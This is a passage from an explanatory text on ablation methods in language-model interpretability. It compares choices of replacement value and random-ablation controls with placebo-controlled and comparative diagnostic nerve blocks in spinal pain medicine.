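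Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, used a checklist adapted from the tests clinicians use for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. It covers 21 symptoms, including unclear meaning, made-up words, repeated phrases, missing function words and drifting off the topic. They damaged five models of about a billion parameters each, gave them 20 prompts and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check the answers for each symptom. The main analysis covers 112,426 outputs.

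They zeroed weights rather than activations, in one of seven weight matrices at a time, four in a layer's attention heads and three in its MLP layer. In some runs they zeroed only a quarter, half or three quarters of the matrix. Zeroing all of the last matrix in an MLP layer has the same effect as overwriting that layer's output with zeros, so the method is close to ablation.

Damage to MLP layers and damage to attention caused similar numbers of symptoms, averaging 1.445 and 1.350 per answer respectively. But the kinds of symptoms differed. Damage to MLP layers more often made the text vague, formulaic or off topic, while damage to attention caused relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. For example, removing one attention matrix from Gemma 3 1B made it describe a scene by repeating the same sentence about a boy pushing a girl. Removing a matrix from an early MLP layer reduced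 its output to little more than the word "the".

To measure the difference, Roll and colleagues treated each set of symptom rates as a list of 21 numbers and calculated the distance between the lists:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{21} (m_i - h_i)^2}$$

Here $m_i$ is the rate of symptom $i$ after damage to the MLP layers and $h_i$ is the rate after damage to attention. The distance was 3.73 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), and removing whole matrices raised it to 8.05 points. It didn't disappear when the cases compared had similar numbers of symptoms, or when the damage had changed the model's next-word predictions by similar amounts, so the MLP damage differed in kind from the attention damage and wasn't just more severe.

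The scoring is less reliable for single symptoms than for the overall pattern. A second scoring model confirmed the broad difference between MLP layers and attention but gave different results on some details. The tested models also always output the most probable next word, which encourages repetition. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The checklist may be too coarse to detect such damage in a large model, so it shouldn't replace the table of tasks.

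The two methods work well together. Han and colleagues also read samples of what their models wrote after the ablations. Models without the language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned correctly, while models without the physical reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences that reached the wrong conclusions. These samples make the accuracy figures much more convincing, because they show the models failed in the way the researchers predicted. If the ablated models had only repeated the word "the", the same fall in accuracy would have been poor evidence that the neurons were involved in physical reasoning.

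## Choosing the value that replaces an activation

Nerve fibres are often silent, so an anaesthetic puts a nerve into a state that also occurs normally. An activation has no silent state, because later layers require a number in every position. A researcher who ablates a part therefore has to replace its activation with some other value. Any value, including zero, has effects of its own, and these can be larger than the effect of losing the part.

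### Five kinds of replacement

Let $A(x)$ be a component's normal activation on prompt $x$, and $a$ the value that replaces it. $D$ is the set of prompts for the task. $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, and $M(x; a)$ is its output after the replacement.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a = 0$ | Does the model need this output at all, including whatever is the same on every prompt? |
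| Mean | $a = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[A(x')]$ | Does the model need the way the output varies between prompts? |
| Resample | $a = A(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$ | Does it matter that the output belongs to this prompt and not another? |
| Counterfactual | $a = A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a matched prompt | Does the output carry the thing that differs between the two prompts? |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, L(M(x; a), M(x))$ | How well could the model do with no information about the prompt from this part? |

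In the last row, $L$ measures how far the output moves from normal. Researchers find $a^*$ by repeatedly adjusting it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

Counterfactual ablation is the activation patching described earlier. The names aren't standard. Heimersheim and Nanda call it resample ablation, while Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use "resample ablation" only for random draws. Li and Janson also introduced optimal ablation.

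The difference between zero and mean ablation is easiest to see by splitting the activation in two, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from it on this prompt. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, while zero ablation also removes $\mu$. The average contains no information about the prompt, but it was present throughout training, so later layers may depend on it.

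### One neuron near 5

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no", and the two answers are equally common. One neuron has the value 6 when the answer should be "yes" and 4 when it should be "no", so its mean is 5. A later threshold unit reads the neuron and computes

$$u = \max(0,\ 5.5 - a)$$

The model's score, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", is $1 - u$. The researcher runs a "yes" prompt and overwrites the neuron:

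| Value written | Threshold unit | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (normal) | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 (mean) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 4 (from a "no" prompt) | 1.5 | −0.5 | No |
| 0 | 5.5 | −4.5 | No |

With the mean, the model gives the same answer less confidently. With the value from the other prompt, it behaves exactly as it would on that prompt. With zero, it makes "no" about 90 times as probable as "yes", although the ratio on a real "no" prompt is only 1.6. This happens because the threshold unit receives a value it never gets in normal use, and its response outweighs everything else. A researcher who tried only zero would greatly overestimate the influence of the neuron, which normally moves the score by at most 1.5.

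The squared change in the score, averaged over both kinds of prompt, is 23.1 for zero, 2.25 for the counterfactual, 1.13 for resampling and 0.63 for the mean. The constant that changes the score least is 4.75, which gives 0.56. Zero, the mean (5) and 4.75 remove the same information, because none of them depends on the prompt. Nearly all of the damage from zero must therefore come from something other than the loss of that information.

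The best constant differs from the mean here because the threshold unit doesn't respond to values above 5.5. Li and Janson show that the mean would be the best constant if everything after the neuron were linear and the researcher measured squared error.

### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two sources of damage, deletion (the loss of information about the prompt) and spoofing (the insertion of false information). Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or give later layers a contradictory mixture of information that never occurred in training.

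Optimal ablation causes the least spoofing of any constant replacement. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random value is a mixture of constants, and no constant does less damage than the optimal one. If zero does more damage than the optimal constant, the extra damage can't come from lost information, since both remove all the information the activation carried.

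To measure the excess, Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 components of GPT-2 small, one at a time, while the model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". They measured damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the ablation moved the output probabilities from normal.

| Replacement | Average damage | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this (median component) |
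|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1 per cent |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7 per cent |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0 per cent |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9 per cent |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100 per cent |

For a typical component, about 89 per cent of the effect of zero ablation and 67 per cent of the effect of mean ablation came from the replacement value. Zero ablation also changed how the components ranked by importance. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.590 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.907 for optimal ablation.

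The counterfactual value looks almost as good as the optimal constant for the median component, but it does more than eight times as much damage on average. A few components must account for most of that gap, possibly the ones that carry the names, since the counterfactual prompts contained different names.

The choice of replacement value also affects how good a proposed circuit looks. Researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand, and Li and Janson compared it with other circuits by ablating everything outside each one. With optimal ablation, keeping only the best circuit of the same size caused 29 per cent less damage than keeping only the handmade one. With the other replacement values, automatically chosen circuits caused 84 to 85 per cent less damage with fewer connections. Much of the handmade circuit's apparent failure may therefore have come from false information entering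 it from outside.

Optimal ablation can err in the opposite direction, making a part look less important than it is, because a constant trained to preserve the output may bring in a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson accept this but consider it unlikely on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms waste capacity. Their own test case gives some reason for doubt, since GPT-2 small has backup heads for completing names. The low figure of 0.0035 is best read as the damage the model can't avoid, which may be less than the part normally contributes.

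### When zero and the mean are reasonable

Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model, though it is nearly neutral for some neurons. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most neurons inside attention heads have values spread evenly around zero, while a minority have values centred elsewhere or clustered around two values. For a neuron with two clusters, the mean may fall in the gap between them, giving later layers an input as unusual as zero.

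They ablated half of these neurons at random in several models. Mistral 7B normally predicted 60.1 per cent of next tokens correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.0 per cent with zeros, 49.7 per cent with means and 51.3 per cent with each neuron's most common value. Values from random inputs lowered it to between 17.9 and 27.0 per cent, but those inputs were mostly nonsense, which made the test harsher than ordinary resampling. No single constant worked best in every model. In an image model, the three did about equally well, and in RoBERTa, another language model, zero did slightly better than the other two when 90 per cent of the neurons were ablated.

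Means can also retain information that ablation is supposed to remove. Researchers often compute a separate mean for each position in the text. If only one prompt in the set is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and ablation changes nothing. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) adds that mean ablation can put the model in an unnatural state, with unpredictable effects on performance, and that it removes variation the model may need. The paper still uses mean ablation, partly because it produces much more complete circuits than patching does. This is probably because patching doesn't change whatever the two prompts share, and the circuit may need some of it.

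### Real values in unreal combinations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying a value from a real prompt often still creates a combination of activations that the model never produces on its own. Suppose two neurons form a pair of values that always lies within 1 unit of the origin, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. If a researcher takes the first neuron's value from one prompt and the second's from the other, the result is (1, 1), which the model never produces because it is 1.41 units from the origin.

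An unnatural combination is harmless if later layers don't respond to the difference, but it misleads if it activates a normally inactive pathway, especially when that pathway produces the answer the researcher expected.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such pathways into four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention disturbed the later layers. Checking that a patched activation resembles natural ones does not guarantee that the intervention avoided these pathways. On a task with the pronouns "he" and "she", the usual distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway.

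A better test was to hold later neurons within their normal ranges and see whether the answer stayed the same. When Liu and Chen applied this to the original models, without planted pathways, none of the successful full patches depended on out-of-range activity, and at most 0.8 per cent did for other standard kinds of patching. But the test detected no more than 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The result is good evidence against the cruder problem of out-of-range activity in patching, but Liu and Chen didn't test zero or mean ablation.

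### A counterfactual pushes towards another answer

A counterfactual value replaces correct information with incorrect information. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier that receives only two possible inputs and relies on one component to distinguish them. If the component's information is removed, the model can do no better than assign each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the component instead carries the value from the other input, the model assigns the wrong answer a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

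Han and colleagues repeated their neuron ablations in Qwen2.5-32B with three kinds of value. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by these amounts:

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 per cent | 6.2 per cent | 8.5 per cent |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 per cent | 8.0 per cent | 6.2 per cent |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 3.7 per cent |
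| Social reasoning | 5.6 per cent | 1.9 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

Replacing activations with counterfactual values did roughly two to eight times as much damage as replacing them with constants. Han and colleagues explain that counterfactual values are "actively misleading" because they push the model towards the wrong answer. The larger effect helps detect that neurons matter, but it overstates how much the model loses without them. Their main conclusion still holds, since every method did more damage within a domain than outside it.

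The choice of the other prompt matters too. Patching a part from prompt 2 into a run on prompt 1 need not have the same size of effect as patching in the opposite direction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference an interaction: the part's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing at the time. In the Colosseum example, the normal score was 5, the Louvre score was −4, and patching the Louvre output into the Colosseum run gave 1, a fall of 4. If patching in the opposite direction raises the Louvre score from −4 to −2, the gain is only 2, and the interaction is

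$$5 - (-2) - 1 + (-4) = 2$$

They prove that the interaction is limited by how far changing the prompt moves the part's activation, how far it moves everything that bypasses the part, and how sharply the later computation curves. Closely matched prompts should therefore give more consistent results. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of heads from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For name completion, the correlation was 0.919 when the prompts differed only by swapping the names, and 0.509 when they differed more.

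Some tasks have no close match. Li and Janson give the pair "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The word "not" shifts every later word by one position, so patching would put the activation for "a" where the activation for "city" belongs.

### Results that change with the value

Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that has learned from examples to add one to every sum. Replacing the activations of the heads responsible restored ordinary addition in 100 per cent of cases, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a prompt-specific value. An effect this strong and specific is unlikely to come from a badly chosen constant.

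In other cases, only part of the conclusion holds when the replacement value changes. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) repeats its mean ablations with zeros in two Llama models. Ablating the proposed circuit still did the most damage on average. But results became less stable in the reverse test, which keeps a group of heads and ablates the rest, and heads that had seemed unimportant sometimes performed well alone.

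*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether ablating heads one at a time can identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The score is the chance that a real backup head ranks above a head that isn't one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.603 when activations were replaced with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means, so a researcher who used zeros might conclude that it barely beats guessing.

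The most worrying example is in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which tests whether circuits found on one band of inputs work better on that band than on others. With resampling, the circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band in every model (p ≤ 0.028). With means, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zeros it vanished. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than real specialisation. The result with means is better evidence for this than the result with zeros, because zeros reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing, leaving little room for a difference to appear.

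### A drug with effects of its own

Clinicians face a similar problem when the injection does more than numb the nerve. Anaesthetic absorbed into the blood may dull pain elsewhere, which is why the sciatica experiment included an injection under the skin. Physicians also often add a steroid as treatment, which reduces inflammation and can relieve pain for days or weeks. Improvement the day after a mixed injection therefore doesn't show that the pain depended on the numbed nerve. Relief within the first few hours is easier to interpret, because steroids usually work more slowly.

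The comparison has limits. A physician can leave out the steroid, but a researcher always has to use some replacement value. A drug in the bloodstream also reaches tissues unconnected to the target nerve, while a replacement value acts only through the connections of the part it replaces. Finally, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with every kind of value and compare the results exactly, whereas a patient's pain may have changed by the next injection.

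### Choosing a value and reporting the result

The researcher should choose the value to fit the claim:

- To show that a part distinguishes between two prompts, use a counterfactual from the closest match available.
- To show that a part carries information that varies across a task, use the mean, or the optimal constant if there is time to train one.
- To show what happens when the output disappears entirely, use zero, and check first whether the part is often near zero in normal runs.
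- Use resampling when the mean is an unrealistic value, and average over many draws.

The researcher should repeat the main result with at least one other kind of replacement value, preferably a constant if the first was a counterfactual, or a counterfactual if the first was a constant. The report should give both effect sizes, the prompts that supplied the values, and any change in the ranking of parts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) follows a similar practice. It tests fixed sets of heads by removal and by patching in two directions, and measures how much the effect depends on the replacement.

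If only replacing the activation with zero has a large effect, the effect probably comes from removing a constant that later layers depend on. If only the counterfactual value has a large effect, the part can push the model towards another answer, but the model may perform well without the part's information. A claim that the model needs the part should rest on an effect that remains when the replacement is the mean or the optimal constant.

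## Controls: placebo injections, repeated blocks and matched random ablations

After one positive block, a physician knows that the patient reported less pain, but not why. Engel and Bogduk (2016), in *Mathematical Validation and Credibility of Diagnostic Blocks for Spinal Pain*, list several possible reasons unrelated to the anaesthetic. The patient may have a placebo response, which is relief caused by expecting relief. Some patients think the physician wants them to report relief, or that they will get treatment only if the result is positive. A patient claiming compensation for an accident may hope that a positive block will support the claim. Chronic pain also rises and falls by itself, and may happen to fall just after the injection.

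Relief without anaesthetic is common. In *Predictive value of a diagnostic block in focal nerve injury* (2018), Malessy, de Boer and colleagues gave 24 patients with an injured sensory nerve three 4 ml injections each, two weeks apart. The patients didn't know that the first and third contained the anaesthetic lidocaine and the second only saline (salt water). The first lidocaine injection relieved 16 patients, and the saline injection gave seven patients relief that lasted for days.

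### Saline and sham injections

The most direct control is to repeat the block with saline. If the pain falls after anaesthetic but not after saline, expectation is a poor explanation for the relief. Neither the patient nor the physician should know which syringe holds the saline, because a physician who knew might place that needle less carefully or hint at what the patient should feel. Engel and Bogduk suggest that the physician fill one syringe with each fluid, then turn away while a nurse picks one according to a random schedule. Someone other than that nurse then asks about the pain.

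Schütz, Cakir and colleagues (2011), in *Diagnostic Value of Lumbar Facet Joint Injection*, added a sham injection to the anaesthetic and saline injections. In the sham, the needle stopped outside the joint and delivered no fluid. Sixty patients with chronic back pain and worn facet joints received all three injections in random order, 8 to 12 hours apart. The anaesthetic and saline went into the joints on both sides, 1.5 ml each time, so these were not medial branch blocks. A drop of at least 2 points on a 10-point pain scale counted as a response.

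After 30 minutes, about 40 of the 60 patients had responded to at least one injection, and about 27 to the anaesthetic. Only about 10 met a stricter standard of at least 2 points more relief from anaesthetic than from saline and no relief from the sham. The sham alone produced a response in 30 per cent of patients. In the first hour, pain fell by an average of 1.4 points after anaesthetic and 1.2 after saline, and the difference was never statistically significant.

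Schütz and colleagues concluded that surgeons should stop relying on a single injection into the joint. Their results don't show that the anaesthetic is useless as a test. They hadn't required an earlier positive block, so many patients may not have had facet joint pain, and anaesthetic should work no better than saline in those patients. Nearly three quarters had worn joints at more than one level, but the physicians injected only one. The fluid may also have leaked out of the joint, as contrast medium did in four of eight other patients the same group injected.

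### A short-acting and a long-acting drug

Placebo injections take extra visits and staff, and some insurers won't pay for them. Many physicians therefore prefer comparative blocks, in which both injections contain anaesthetic, one short-acting (usually lidocaine) and one long-acting (usually bupivacaine). If the numbed nerve carries the pain, bupivacaine should relieve it for longer. A patient whose relief comes only from expectation can't tell the drugs apart.

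Barnsley, Lord and colleagues (1993), in *False-positive rates of cervical zygapophysial joint blocks*, used this method on 55 patients with neck pain after car accidents. (Zygapophysial joints are also called facet joints.) Each patient had had a positive medial branch block with one of the drugs, chosen at random, and then received the other. Of the 60 joints tested, 44 passed. The second block failed to confirm the other 16, or 27 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 38). It didn't relieve pain from two of these joints, and for the remaining 14, both blocks worked but the patient didn't report longer relief from bupivacaine.

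Most of that figure comes from the rule about duration. If Barnsley and colleagues had required only that both blocks relieve the pain, 2 of the 60 joints (3 per cent) would have failed.

Lord, Barnsley and Bogduk (1995), in *The utility of comparative local anesthetic blocks versus placebo-controlled blocks*, tested the duration rule in 50 similar patients. Each received lidocaine, bupivacaine and saline on separate occasions in random order. The researchers treated the result of all three injections as correct and checked how well the two anaesthetic blocks alone predicted it.

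| Rule for a positive result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Relief both times, longer from bupivacaine | 54 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Relief both times, any duration | 100 per cent | 65 per cent |

Without the duration rule, 35 per cent of the patients whom the full series ruled out still tested positive on both blocks. The rule reduced this to 12 per cent, but it also rejected nearly half of the patients who had passed the full series, so some of Barnsley's 14 joints were probably painful after all. The 100 per cent sensitivity without the rule is less impressive than it looks, because the same two anaesthetic injections counted towards both the two-block result and the full-series result. Lord and colleagues recommend placebo-controlled blocks when a mistake would be serious, such as before surgery.

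Drugs don't always last as long as they should, either. Engel and Bogduk cite studies in which the long-acting drug consistently outlasted the short-acting one in the same patient, but the study Levin discusses found no such difference. Relief can also far outlast both drugs. Sherwood and colleagues cite studies in which 11 to more than 50 per cent of medial branch blocks, some with added steroid, had a lasting therapeutic effect. *Medial Branch Blocks for Diagnosis of Facet Joint Pain Etiology* puts relief in a separate "prolonged" category if it lasts more than 7 hours with lidocaine or 24 hours with bupivacaine. A patient with prolonged relief may still report that the long-acting drug worked for longer, but numbness alone can't explain relief that lasts for days.

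### How often a guess would pass

Engel and Bogduk calculated the probability that a patient who was only guessing would report the correct pattern of relief. They call one minus this probability the credibility of the result. In all four of their protocols, the first injection is an anaesthetic.

| Protocol | Chance of guessing correctly | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, one with each anaesthetic | 1/2 | 50 per cent |
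| Two blocks, anaesthetic drawn at random each time | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 75 per cent |
| Three blocks, the last two being saline and the other anaesthetic in random order | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 75 per cent |
| Three blocks, the last two drawn at random from saline and both anaesthetics | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18 | 94 per cent |

(Engel and Bogduk round the thirds to 0.33, which gives them 94.6 per cent, or about 95.)

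The first protocol, which Barnsley and colleagues used, is weak because a patient who knows that the drugs will alternate has to guess only once. If patients who can't tell the drugs apart guess at random, as many should guess right as wrong, so the 14 wrong answers suggest that about 14 of the 44 joints passed by luck. Choosing the drug at random for each injection raises the credibility to 75 per cent at no extra cost, but Engel and Bogduk found no published report of physicians doing so.

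They also write that a physician can be 75 per cent confident that such a response is genuine, which doesn't follow. The answer depends on how many patients are guessing. Suppose that half of the patients have genuine relief and always report the right pattern, while the rest guess. With two randomised blocks, the share of passing patients whose relief is genuine is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 0.80$$

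If only a fifth of the patients have genuine relief, the share drops to 50 per cent. The corresponding figures for the fourth protocol are 95 and 82 per cent.

### The inconsistency rate

For thirty years, researchers reported results like Barnsley's 27 per cent as the false-positive rate of a single block. Klessinger and Bogduk (2023), in *Are false-positive rates of diagnostic medial branch blocks correct?*, pointed out that these results measure a different quantity. (Bogduk also worked on the 1993 study.) The table shows the four possible outcomes when a second test checks the first block.

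| | Second test positive | Second test negative |
|---|---|---|
| First block positive | A | B |
| First block negative | C | D |

The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that test positive, or B/(B + D). The published figures are instead B/(A + B), the share of positive first blocks that the second block did not confirm. Klessinger and Bogduk call this the inconsistency rate.

The false-positive rate cannot be calculated from these studies, because patients with a negative first block never had a second one. Barnsley's study found 44 true positives and 16 false positives, but the numbers of false negatives and true negatives are unknown. The false-positive rate would be 50 per cent if there were 16 true negatives, but 10 per cent if there were 144.

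Filling in the missing cells wouldn't fully solve the problem. Klessinger and Bogduk note that a test needs to be checked against an independent standard, and a second block only repeats the same test. They also doubt that anyone will collect the data, since repeating a block that didn't work burdens the patient and is ethically questionable. By their calculation, it would take seven more blocks to show with 95 per cent confidence that one negative result was wrong.

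Malessy and colleagues did repeat the block in everyone, though at injured sensory nerves instead of medial branches. Their results for individual patients fill all four cells:

| | Second lidocaine block relieved pain | Second lidocaine block did not |
|---|---|---|
| First lidocaine block relieved pain | 10 | 6 |
| First lidocaine block did not | 0 | 8 |

The inconsistency rate is 6/16, or 38 per cent. The false-positive rate would be 6/14, or 43 per cent, if the second block were a perfect standard, but it was not, because saline had also relieved two of the ten patients who responded to lidocaine both times.

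Using the wrong name can lead to a wrong calculation. Suppose a physician takes 27 per cent as the false-positive rate, assumes that the block detects every case, and believes that 30 per cent of patients have facet joint pain. The probability that a positive result is correct then appears to be

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.27} \approx 0.61$$

In Barnsley's patients, however, the second block confirmed 44 of 60 positive results, or 73 per cent. That figure already reflects how common the condition was among the people tested, so the physician has counted the condition's rarity twice. Jung and colleagues still use the old term, describing the single medial branch block as having a high false-positive rate.

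### Repeating a block that spreads

Van Oosterwyck and colleagues give spread as one reason for these high rates. But a second block can expose an error only if the error doesn't happen again. If anaesthetic reaches the same neighbouring nerve both times, both blocks relieve the pain and the wrong diagnosis counts as confirmed. The inconsistency rate therefore misses many of the mistakes that spread causes.

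A saline control doesn't expose spread either. If the pain comes from a neighbouring nerve that the injection also reaches, the anaesthetic relieves it and the saline doesn't, which is the same result as when the pain comes from the targeted nerve. The duration rule fails too, because bupivacaine should also outlast lidocaine on the wrong nerve.

The earlier L4 and L5 example shows how little a second block may add. The two roots are equally likely to be the source, and the chance of relief is 90 per cent if anaesthetic reaches the painful root and 10 per cent if it doesn't. If the anaesthetic never leaves L4, two positive L4 blocks give

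$$P(\text{L4} \mid \text{two positives}) = \frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.988$$

Now suppose that anaesthetic injected at L4 also reaches L5 in 46.1 per cent of patients, and that the flow is the same at both injections. If L5 is the source, the chance of two positive blocks is

$$0.461 \times 0.9^2 + 0.539 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.379$$

and the probability that L4 is the source is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.379} \approx 0.68$$

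If the spread instead varies independently between injections, the chance of two positive blocks when L5 is the source is 0.469², or about 0.22, and the probability that L4 is the source rises to 79 per cent.

| Spread from L4 to L5 | Probability of L4 after one positive block | After two positive blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 per cent | 98.8 per cent |
| 46.1 per cent, same both times | 66 per cent | 68 per cent |
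| 46.1 per cent, independent each time | 66 per cent | 79 per cent |

If the same spread recurs with each injection, repeated positive L4 blocks cannot raise the probability that L4 is the source above 68.4 per cent. After a first positive block, a second would be positive 90 per cent of the time if the diagnosis were correct and 81 per cent of the time if it were wrong. Even if the spread is independent each time, it takes five positive blocks to pass 95 per cent. Most patients probably fall between these cases, since their anatomy stays the same but the needle position and flow vary.

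To control for spread, a clinician can selectively block the neighbouring nerve. As calculated earlier, if a single L5 block fails to relieve the pain, the probability that L4 is the source rises to about 95 per cent. Five L4 blocks that each relieve the pain would raise it as much, provided that spread is independent from one block to the next.

*Clinical classification in low back pain*, a review of diagnostic rules, accepts any of three standards for facet joint pain. The first is relief from blocking the suspected joint and no marked effect from blocking a joint that isn't painful. The second is relief on two occasions one to two weeks apart, and the third is a comparative block with two drugs. If the anaesthetic spreads to the same structure each time, only a block at a second site can expose the spread, and only if it numbs that structure.

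### Ablating random parts

A placebo injection controls for the patient's expectations, which have no counterpart in a network, so ablation needs no placebo. The closest equivalent is to overwrite an activation with its own value, which leaves the output unchanged. This is uninformative, as is repeating an ablation on the same prompt, which gives the same result.

Ablation needs controls for two other problems. Removing any large set of parts does some general damage. Researchers also usually report the parts with the largest effects out of hundreds or thousands, and some of those effects are large by chance.

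To measure general damage, a researcher ablates a random set of other parts, matched to the circuit in number and type. If the circuit has ten attention heads and two MLP layers, so does the random set. Li and Subramani build their measure of necessity on this comparison:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with random set ablated} - \text{accuracy with circuit ablated}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

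Suppose a model scores 90 per cent when intact, 75 per cent without the random set and 30 per cent without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is (75 − 30)/90, or 0.5. Ablating the circuit lowers the score by 60 points, but ablating any set of that size and type would have lowered it by 15.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing five chosen heads lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 per cent. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by an average of 6.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.8. With that much variation, a single random set is a poor control. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) instead compares the circuit with a distribution of random circuits. A researcher might require that ablating the circuit do more damage than ablating 95 per cent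 of the random circuits.

A random control can also overturn a result. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), damaged models made naming errors like those of people with aphasia, but damaging random sets of units matched the patients' overall pattern of errors as well as damaging units chosen by a localisation test. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing all the layers of one chosen type from a small Qwen model harmed its predictions less than removing the same number of layers at random. Without the control, the harm might have looked like evidence that the chosen layers were especially important.

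Matching random neurons by number and type may not be enough, because researchers often choose neurons that are unusually active, and overwriting a large activation makes a larger change than overwriting a small one. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter control for neurons linked to particular languages. The researchers picked random neurons from the same layers and shifted their activations by the same amount relative to their normal variation. In Llama-3.1-8B, this did about 1 per cent as much damage as shifting the language neurons, so the size of the change can't explain the effect.

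Sometimes no matched set exists. For example, a circuit that includes 24 of a model's 26 MLP layers, roughly the size of the addition circuits in Gemma 2 2B, leaves only two for the control.

### Language units and random units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and recorded each layer's output vector. Each position in each layer's vector counts as one unit, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096 has 131,072 units. They labelled the units whose activity differed most between sentences and made-up words "language units".

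In ten models, they then ablated the most selective 0.125 to 1 per cent of all units and compared the damage with that from ablating three random sets of the same size. With the top 1 per cent ablated, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", whereas with random units ablated it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

Ablating 0.125 per cent of the units had a large effect on tests of grammar and language understanding when they were language units (a Cohen's d of 0.8) and a small one when they were chosen at random (0.1). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. With the same method, ablating "reasoning units" did more damage than ablating random units in only three of the ten models, and ablating "social units" did so in four.

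This is good evidence that the language units matter more than an average unit. But AlKhamissi and colleagues drew the random units from the rest of each model without matching them by layer or normal activity, so part of the difference may come from where the language units lie or how active they are.

In a follow-up study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used the same method to look for units that respond to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Replacing the top 1 per cent of units with zeros lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop for the selected units ranged from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek. When the replacement values were means instead of zeros, replacing the selected units again lowered accuracy more than replacing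 random ones.

### Choosing the largest of many effects

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 156 components matters for a task, but the choice of prompts gives each measured effect a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest effect will then typically be about 5 points, and a researcher who reports only that one will be reporting random error. About eight of the effects will be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

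*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond. The 2025 paper reports a similar result in a version of BERT, a language model, that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive. The BERT test was a search for correlations, but the paper also cites work in which methods for finding circuits produced explanations of random networks.

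One remedy is to use a stricter significance threshold. For 156 tests, the simplest correction divides 0.05 by 156, which gives about 0.0003. Another remedy is to run the whole procedure on a network with random weights and check whether effects of similar size appear.

For ablation, the simplest remedy is to choose the parts on one set of prompts and measure the damage on another, because chance errors in the first set don't carry over to the second. Li and Subramani tested their circuits this way, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of their sentence pairs for each step.

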